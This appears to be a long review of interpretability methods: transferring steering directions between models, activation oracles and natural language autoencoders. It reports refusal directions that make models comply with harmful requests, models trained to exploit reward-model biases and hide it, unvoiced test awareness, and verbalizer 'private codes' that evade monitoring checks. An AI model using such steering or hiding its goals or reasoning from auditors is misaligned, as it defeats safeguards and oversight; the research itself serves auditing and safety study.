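Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal in which steering with directions carried from another model worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters, but less well in smaller ones. In their own refusal experiments, however, the two smallest target models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102%. Transfer also worked between models of very different sizes. A refusal direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter one. *VERS* (2026) reports that a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model shortened the reasoning of other Qwen models at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters.

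Agarwal's evidence seems fairly weak. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports that Agarwal compared five models and that carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, against 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant, and any size threshold based on five models is uncertain.

Small models did make poor sources of correctness directions for ARC. With task prompts, directions from the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89% of the ARC gain, depending on the target, while every larger source averaged at least 86%. Larger sources also had better coverage on this task. But the small models' directions barely worked on ARC even in the models they came from, where one raised accuracy by four points and the other lowered it by three, so there was little benefit to transfer.

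The coverage account is least able to explain an earlier study by Oozeer and colleagues, who transferred steering directions for refusal and for removing backdoors between models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes their maps as mainly non-linear autoencoders, trained on the same data as the steering directions, and their results with linear maps as mixed or negative. Maps trained on that data should have covered the directions well, and in the experiments by Armstrong's group, linear maps fitted only on task prompts recovered 101% of refusal steering. The disagreement must therefore have another cause, perhaps a difference in the behaviours or the fitting procedure. Using a non-linear map also didn't make up for missing data. When fitted only on ordinary questions, linear and non-linear maps both recovered 54% of refusal steering.

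Coverage also does not indicate which layers to connect. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) carried a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama into other models and measured how often those models then complied with harmful requests. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the rate was 89% with a map that combined several layers but 2% with a map between layers at the same relative depth. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the combined map gave 20% and the same-depth map gave 52%. Armstrong and colleagues steered most targets halfway through their layers, but had to use a later layer in Qwen2.5 72B. They discovered this only by testing that model's own refusal direction, which had no effect at the halfway point.

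### When a carried tool saves work

Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another saves no labelling. The task prompts have to include both harmful and harmless instructions, and anyone who has sorted prompts into those groups can calculate the target model's own direction by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. Armstrong and colleagues did this with 16 prompts of each kind and recovered 97% of the usual native effect, compared with 103% for carried directions over the same seeds.

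Carrying a direction from one model to another is more useful for correctness and sentiment, where text is easier to collect than to label. With 200 unlabelled questions from ARC, carried directions recovered 88% of the gain. Armstrong and colleagues also built directions from the target's activations without labels, but even the best of these was worse than using no direction. A carried ARC direction worked only about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions, so building it in the target was better when more labels were available. For sentiment, a probe carried with the help of ten unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

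Even these tools need some calibration in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues chose the steering strength for each target using that model's own refusal direction, which someone with only a direction carried over from another model could not do.

Their tests also cover only simple directions whose purpose was already known, not circuits or SAE features, though Chen and colleagues have carried SAE weights between models in a similar way. Researchers can only choose task prompts if they know what kind of text the tool operates on, which is easy for refusal or film reviews. An auditor looking for a hidden habit with an unknown trigger would not know which prompts to add, and the GSM8K results show how badly a map can fail without them.

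## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A verbalizer takes a question in ordinary English along with the activations, so an auditor could ask about things that nobody had in mind when training it. A refusal direction measures only one property, which somebody has to choose before collecting any data. The verbalizer is more flexible because it is a whole language model, which is also why information from its own training can get into its answers.

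### Putting activations into a prompt

The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model. Patchscopes, an early method, uses this copy without further training. Researchers save an activation from the target model, put it in place of the copy's own activation at one token, and let the copy continue the text. The results are unreliable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Patchscopes test twice, changing only how they distributed the work over their processors, average accuracy changed from 0.38 to 0.49.

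One likely reason is that the copy has never had to process activations inserted from elsewhere. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained the copy to answer questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues built on this work, and call their verbalizers activation oracles. They insert activations in four steps:

1. Run the target model on some text and save one or more activations from a single layer.
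2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, using the formula below.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

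The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 200), then h has length 5 and v becomes (0, 5), so h′ = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would have the same effect. Rescaling lets researchers insert activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjusting the scale each time, but it discards any information in the length of v. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h, as Pan's group had done. When they replaced it after the second layer, activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

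### Making the questions and answers

Each conversation in Pan's dataset has a system prompt that gives the assistant a trait or rule, such as talking like a pirate, followed by a user's message and the assistant's reply. A commercial language model wrote the conversations, as well as questions about the assistant, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and their answers. During training, the verbalizer receives the target model's activations for part of a conversation and learns to give the dataset's answer.

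If the activations always came from the system prompt, the verbalizer could succeed just by recovering the word "pirate". So for some examples, Pan and colleagues used only activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. Attention has carried information from the system prompt into these later positions, so the verbalizer can learn to find it there.

The dataset covers only one kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues added two others, for a total of a million examples.

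| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | What text comes just before or after these activations? |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Questions about the assistant's instructions |

In context prediction, the original text provides the answer, so researchers can make as much training data as they like without human labels. But the task also trains the oracle to reconstruct text from activations. This is called text inversion, and it makes many of the later tests hard to interpret.

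Karvonen and colleagues trained separate oracles for Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Training took little compute. The Qwen oracle needed ten hours on one high-end processor.

The oracles answered questions from seven classification datasets left out of training, such as what language a sentence was in, whether a headline was about China, and whether a historical figure was male. Each oracle received a single activation from near the end of the text. The oracles did better than untrained copies of the models, which scored close to chance. They also worked on activations from some layers not used in training, but not on those from very early layers.

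Some of these new datasets tested skills covered in training, which included questions about people's gender and about whether a text mentioned a particular place. An oracle could also answer most of the test questions by recovering a few words of the text. The results are therefore better evidence that oracles can handle new prompts than that they can describe a new behaviour.

### Four audits of fine-tuned models

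The more ambitious tests used models with implanted behaviours. The first used the 20 versions of Gemma that hint at a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked the oracle for the secret word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Results were noticeably better when they took only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, but an auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't tell which position worked best.

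A second test used versions of Gemma that each treated every user as one particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. The oracle named the right gender 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In the third, Llama followed hidden instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random letters and digits. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations. Prompts that led the target model to reveal the secret did better than both on this task, but on the word and gender tasks the oracle did at least as well as such prompts.

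For the fourth audit, the researchers trained Qwen and Gemma models to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one's activations from the other's, and gave the oracle the difference. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read ten of the oracle's descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an existing method designed for such differences. To score 2, a hypothesis only had to identify the rough topic of the fine-tuning. Higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic.

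The work's central claim rests on these audits. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, but the oracles recovered information that existed only in the fine-tuned model's weights. In a summary of the research, Anthropic calls this "extreme generalization".

Generalising to a fine-tuned model may be less extreme than it sounds, because light fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights and activations similar. This is why many probes and sparse autoencoders keep working afterwards. A model that learns to keep the word "moon" secret probably represents it much as the original model did, so the oracle would have to recognise a familiar concept in an unexpected place rather than learn a new representation. That would still be useful for audits, because most secrets worth finding would involve familiar concepts.

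Training the oracle on the secret-keeping model itself can make it worse at recovering the secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained this way recovered their own model's secret word only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. A probe could still detect the word inside the failing oracles.

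### The effect of more varied training data

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on system prompts alone, on system prompts and classification, and on the full mixture. Training on the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

The full mixture was larger and more varied, so the researchers tried to separate the two effects by training two Qwen oracles on 400,000 examples each. One was trained on system prompts and classification, and the other on a mixture that was 60% context prediction. The second did better on most tests, despite having far fewer question-and-answer examples. Using all one million examples improved the results further.

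Varied data also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. With system prompts alone, the best learning rate gave 91% on the gender task and the second-best gave 65%, while results with the full mixture were fairly stable. This supports the hope that simply adding data will make oracles more general, although the experiments don't show which questions oracles still can't answer. In the same summary, Anthropic notes that an oracle won't reveal what nobody thinks to ask about.

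### The same score without activations

To test the usual benchmarks, Li and colleagues gave verbalizers trained with Pan's method a task from earlier research. For example, the target model processes a passage that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Other questions are about which company makes a product, which constellation a star belongs to, or where a dish comes from.

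In the control, the same language model received the passage and the question as text, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six categories.

| Model | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

If anything, the scoring favoured the verbalizers, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens and the text-only models tended to be wordy.

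The verbalizer must have read something from the activations, since it had no other access to the passage. But it might have read only that the passage mentioned Japan, and then supplied "yen" from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. If a model can do a task equally well from the text, success on that task cannot show that a verbalizer provides privileged information.

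They tested whether text inversion was a realistic explanation:

1. Record the target model's activations for a passage at layer 15.
2. Give them to a separate model trained to reconstruct the original text. Its training data were 8.8 million passages from a web-search collection.
3. Give the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary language model that receives no activations.

With activations from every token, the reconstruction was almost perfect, scoring about 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which an exact copy gets 100. The ordinary Llama then averaged 0.64 on the reconstructed passages, the same as the trained verbalizer. It did worse than the verbalizer on athletes' sports and positions but better on the origins of dishes.

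A single activation preserved much less. The best reconstruction model kept the sentence structure but got the stadium wrong, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". A verbalizer that works from one activation could make a similar mistake in an answer that sounds just as plausible.

The inversion test shows that a verbalizer could do this task by recovering the text, though it may not work that way. Even so, its answers count as evidence about the target model's knowledge only if the verbalizer passes a test that text inversion would fail.

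### Reading a different model

Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Ministral's accuracy was 0.00 on country currencies, compared with 0.79 when Llama read its own activations. In the other five categories, Ministral's accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. Given activations for a passage about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral answered that the dish came from Japan.

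The Ministral verbalizer had learned enough about Llama's activations to give reasonable descriptions of the assistant's behaviour when asked questions like those in Pan's dataset, but this did not carry over to new kinds of questions.

The cause of this clear failure to generalise is uncertain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have trained the verbalizer well enough. Karvonen and colleagues cite other work in which verbalizers did interpret a different model's activations, though models explained their own computations better. A verbalizer copied from the target model could have this advantage because it encodes information the same way, or because it has the same knowledge and can fill gaps with the right answers. The currency task can't distinguish these explanations.

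### Facts about imaginary people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 imaginary people with six attributes each, including country, favourite food and favourite sport. They fine-tuned the target model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, but didn't show these texts to the verbalizer. They then gave the verbalizer the target's activations for "My name is" followed by a person's name.

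There are three versions of the dataset:

- In the original, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the same attributes are redistributed at random. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and attributes are invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The table gives Llama's accuracy averaged over the six attributes. The text-only model saw the name but had no fine-tuning on the biographies.

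| Dataset | Text only | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

A verbalizer can easily seem to have found hidden knowledge. On the original version, it named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only model. But on the shuffled version, where the name gave no clue, it was right only 3% of the time.

Li and colleagues also scored the verbalizer's answers for the model trained on shuffled facts against the original attributes. Accuracy on countries rose from 3% to 94%. The verbalizer was naming the country that suited the person's name, although the target model had learned a different one.

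The verbalizer's score of zero on invented people is harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts, and it completed sentences about these people correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But the verbalizer would have had to produce words it had never encountered, such as "Zephyrball", so it might have failed even if it could read familiar concepts perfectly.

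The facts may also be hard to find in the activations for a person's name. On an enlarged fantasy dataset with about ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe averaged only 25%. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on this invented world, but not on the people in the test, so that it had the vocabulary to answer, and it averaged 24%. The similar scores could be weak evidence that the verbalizer was reading the target model's knowledge, but guessing common answers might account for much of both. The same verbalizer also reported facts that its target model had never learned.

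### Whether activation oracles answer the objection

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on a version of PersonaQA. The original data weren't public, so they recreated the shuffled version with advice from Li's group, using 100 people and 50,000 texts. They chose the shuffled version because the names gave no useful clues but the answers were ordinary words.

For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with untrained copies to about 14% with fully trained oracles. The Claude Haiku oracle reached 35%. Both figures are well above the 4% that Li's verbalizer averaged on shuffled facts, but several things differ between the experiments:

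- The oracles learned from far more varied data.
- Karvonen's group asked natural questions, such as "What is this person's favorite food?", while Li's group asked the verbalizer to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of".
- Karvonen's group accepted some synonyms, such as "America" for "United States".
- The people, the target models and the fine-tuning were different.

The baseline is the more serious problem. Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracles with untrained copies that received the activations, not with a trained model that received only the name. Shuffling breaks the link between a name and its attributes, but it doesn't change how common each attribute is. If 30 of the 100 people like football, an oracle that always answers "football" would get 30% on sport, which adds 5 percentage points to the average over six attributes. Training might raise the score partly by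 teaching the oracle to give short, common answers.

Li and colleagues found this kind of effect with Patchscopes, which scored 24% on favourite sport and 27% on favourite board game for the shuffled people, compared with 19% on each for a text-only model given the same number of attempts.

Researchers could settle the matter for the oracles by marking the oracles' answers against the unshuffled attributes, as Li's group did, or by giving the same oracles activations from a target model that never saw the biographies. Without such a control, the PersonaQA results don't answer the objection. They don't confirm it either, because the target models may have had little stable knowledge for the oracles to read. Those models recalled over 80% of the facts when asked open-ended questions but got only about 55% of yes-or-no questions right.

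The secret-word audit is a better answer. The prompt contains no clue to the word, and the oracle comes from a model that never learned the secret, so neither text inversion nor the oracle's own knowledge can explain a score of 21%. The gender audit has the same strength. In the audit of harmful advice, subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of what they share, including most of the information about the prompt. The base64 task is weaker evidence because an oracle could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it.

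So oracles can sometimes read information that only the target model has. A correct answer on an ordinary task doesn't show that the oracle used such information. Also, all the audits used implanted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to read.

### Vague answers and invented details

In early 2026, people who tried the published oracles on other tasks were often disappointed. On a varied set of reasoning problems, a language model judged about half of one oracle's answers vague or generic. The same oracle kept answering 10 or 12 when asked to predict the results of sums from activations, whatever the sum.

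These users also tested the oracle on activations from identical phrases that had appeared after complete problems and after problems that lacked a necessary number. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It seemed to respond mostly to the words themselves and little to what the target model had read earlier.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* addresses the problems of vagueness, invented details and text inversion. It attributes part of the problem to Pan's dataset, whose questions often ask for details of a complicated system prompt. If those details are hard to recover from the activations, training rewards the model for guessing.

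For the replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the target model's written reasoning, split it in two, and wrote a question about the second part. The question, which could be about what the model is about to reconsider, had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The improved recipe also uses text written by the target model for context prediction, supplies activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubles the strength of the inserted activations.

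The same work introduced AObench, a set of 11 tests. Some require an oracle to name secret words or the numbers in a calculation. Others check whether its answers are specific, or whether they change when the same tokens follow different text. The new recipe raised a Qwen3 8B oracle's overall score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single step was replacing Pan's dataset, which raised the score to 0.310.

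*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that a combined measure of avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain, but many answers are still vague. The paper describes the improvement as marginal in capability and substantial in usability.

Some earlier failures were partly due to how answers were scored. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the target model was being sycophantic (saying what the user wanted to hear), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, because it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic. Scoring can't explain every poor result, because the early users also calculated an AUC for sycophancy with a larger Qwen model and got only 0.60, although they used just 20 prompts.

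### Confidence and the missing comparison

An oracle's answer doesn't reliably show whether it is a guess, but repeating the question helps identify guesses. On the secret-word task, the oracle's first answer was right 46.6% of the time when it read a single activation. If researchers kept an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4% of cases met this threshold, so the filter discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers.

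*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the same kind of task, with four oracles. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 attempts gave the best-calibrated estimates. If an auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

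Agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, though. A verbalizer that consistently infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz would look very confident. Anthropic's summary describes a subtler version of this problem. A target model might represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could combine those facts and report an inference the target never made.

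The most informative baseline would be a model trained on the same questions as the oracle but given the preceding text instead of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports one early attempt at this, in which the baseline performed about as well as the oracle, but the result was too uncertain to treat as strong evidence. Even a reliable tie would need careful interpretation, because a copy of the target model that reads the same text can compute the same activations itself.

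Such a tie would matter most for monitoring, where the text is available and a text-only model would do the same job. It would matter less for auditing a fine-tuned model, because a text-only copy of the original wouldn't contain the secret. The same researchers also trained oracles on narrow tasks and compared them with linear probes. The oracles consistently matched the probes but never did significantly better, so a probe, which is simpler, was just as good for a property that an auditor can name and label in advance.

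## Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models trained without questions. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few sentences, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those sentences alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

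### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. The reconstructor does too, but it stops at the layer under study, which is usually about two-thirds of the way through. An activation makes the round trip in four steps:

1. Run the target model on some text, save one activation h, and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply h by a constant and put it into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in place of one token's embedding.
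3. Let the verbalizer write an explanation of four or five short snippets.
4. Give the explanation to the reconstructor in another fixed prompt, take its activation at the last token, and apply a learned affine map to get the rebuilt activation ĥ.

Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

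FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, then the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

A plain copy of the target model produces nonsense as a verbalizer, because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word's embedding. Both the verbalizer and the reconstructor therefore get a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus reads text that breaks off at a random point and summarizes the features a language model would probably be representing there. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the target model's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

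After the warm start, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

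### What the reward leaves out

An explanation affects the reward only through ĥ, the activation that the reconstructor builds from it, so a true sentence and a false one that lead to the same ĥ get the same reward. The reconstructor also keeps learning from whatever the verbalizer writes, so it can adapt to odd or inaccurate text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable, or its meaning to relate to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

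Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how the reward affects bad explanations. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B and changed only the warm-start summaries. In one run, they ended every summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat this, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 iterations. Explanations have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to distinguish activations.

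In another run, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible given the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning removed statements that carried no information but not false ones. It also made the normal NLA less accurate, lowering its share of plausible claims from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

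A few correct words may account for some of the score. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part of the summary about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

### An audit of a model with an implanted goal

The best evidence that NLAs can reveal something beyond their training data comes from a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Earlier researchers had pretrained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

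Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the case to an automated investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. The investigator could talk to the model and, in some runs, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The NLA and the SAE had learned from general text that did not mention the study.

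Investigators with only conversation and an NLA could identify the root cause. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's explanations of its activations, and found one that attributed the behaviour to known biases of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for what the habits had in common. The NLA was less useful for finding more of the habits. It added nothing when the investigator could search the pretraining documents alone, because a search for "reward model" found the fictitious study almost immediately.

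There are two reasons for caution. First, the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained information from the fictitious study. The verbalizer might therefore have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and filled in the rest from its own weights, much as Li's verbalizer named a country that matched a person's name. Second, the result depended on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

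The failure at the later layer weakens the objection about memory. The NLAs trained on that layer presumably started from the same weights and recognised the individual biases, so if memory were enough, they should have mentioned reward models too. The earlier activations therefore probably contained something the later ones lacked, even if the verbalizer took some of its wording from memory. But an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

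### Copies and combinations the verbalizer has not seen

A stricter test is to train an NLA on the original model and apply it unchanged to a fine-tuned copy, so that the NLA's weights cannot contain the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with 12 models that had each learned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without using the word. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions.

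Hints in the text could account for some of those mentions, but not for the results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The researchers ran the same prompt through an original model and its secret-keeping copy, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the difference to the original model's verbalizer. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the copies. They were most informative at positions before the user's message, when the copy had not yet written anything. The NLAs also reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned copies about as well as those from the originals, except in the largest model.

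The verbalizers had learned only from single activations, so a difference between activations is an unfamiliar input. The same researchers used word analogies to check that the verbalizers handled such combinations sensibly. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". The explanations mentioned the fourth word of an analogy 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In analogies where explanations of the third word's activation alone never mentioned the fourth word, explanations of the combination did so 77% to 82% of the time.

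Most of these tests lack a comparison with a model that just reads the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that such a model would probably do well on the evaluations they used to track training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) therefore looked for facts that a model seems to represent but can't easily report. They gave Qwen3 8B either a text or NLA explanations of a few activations from that text, and asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language.

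With almost all of the 32 wordings tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the explanations. Li's verbalizers, by contrast, did no better than a model that read the text. The advantage of reading the explanations may disappear with a stronger reader, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

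A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. To detect when Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A transcript counted as showing awareness if a grader decided that at least one explanation described the situation as a test.

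By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers checked the measure by making the model more or less likely to suspect a test. Adding a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations raised awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some differences were small enough to be noise.

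These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but they don't give the percentages an absolute meaning. If each explanation has an independent chance p of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts that count is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, and with p = 1%, about 39%. Reading more tokens would raise the figure even if the model didn't change. A value of 20% therefore doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

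The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In an evaluation where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure found awareness less often than the model said that the scenario looked like a test. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can miss a short remark in a long response. But even explanations for tokens right next to such a remark did not mention a test, so a low reading is weak evidence that a model is unaware.

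### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the target model has just read. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly said that the text was about someone's real name, but it offered three names, all wrong.

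Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in their own NLAs. By Zhang and Turner's account of the results for Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of the NLA's claims about theme, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details. Even the false claims were usually on a related subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA referred to a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

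True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in explanations of neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic's researchers look for themes that repeat across several explanations. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more on average, but the results were too noisy to check any individual claim.

These error rates apply only to claims about the text. Claims about what the model is planning might be more or less reliable.

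In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved, which agrees with Zhang and Turner's result. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In each, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims that could be checked against it. Yet a language model given only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Explanations can thus contain much information about a text while getting most of their specific claims wrong.

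### Changing one claim at a time

In July 2026, Dingeto examined which claims the reconstruction depends on. The audit used the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and ordinary web text. Dingeto scored each reconstruction by

r = (cosine similarity − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

where the chance level comes from comparing reconstructions with the wrong activations. The average score was 0.84. A language model then changed one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative, such as a different name, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited text. Dingeto called a claim "grounded" if this lowered r by more than 0.05.

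About 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, or 4% with a lower threshold of 0.02. Paraphrasing a whole explanation preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words preserved only 4%. The reconstructor was evidently using the explanation's general meaning and very little of its detail.

The 2% figure is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control with topics known to be in the activations, it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still low. Explanations also tend to repeat themselves, so the reconstructor may recover a changed detail from another sentence.

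The verbalizer may be adding details that aren't in the activations, rather than misreading ones that are. Linear probes on the same activations recovered specific facts only about 6% better than chance, compared with 18% for the general topic. If a detail is absent from an activation, even a better verbalizer can't recover it. It should leave the detail out, but the reward doesn't encourage this.

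Dingeto found a different problem when training small models on artificial stories. Each story gave a name, a place and an object before the point where the NLA read the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. In one story, the name, place and object were Mia, a forest and a compass. The explanation described Mia at a market with a mirror and then painting, and it scored 0.94.

Changing the correct word "Mia" lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing the false words "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. "Paint" described an activity that the story had not reached, so the activation could not have contained it. The verbalizer and reconstructor used these false words as signals for something else. Dingeto calls this a private code, and such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

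Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on that verbalizer's output. For the kinds of detail that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also looked for hidden messages by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction hardly worsened, and they concluded that there was little sign of a code. Those tests would detect a code that depended on exact wording, but they could miss one that carried information in false claims, because the claims would keep their meaning when paraphrased or translated.

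Anthropic's NLAs may not contain such codes. The artificial stories had a tiny vocabulary, and Dingeto attributes the ungrounded claims in the Qwen NLA to missing information rather than codes. But a similar pattern appeared in Pythia 160M, a small model pretrained on real text, where 48% of the words an NLA named affected the reconstruction but only 6% were in the text. Researchers could look for codes in larger models directly by training another reconstructor for a released NLA.

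### Identifying an activation without explaining it

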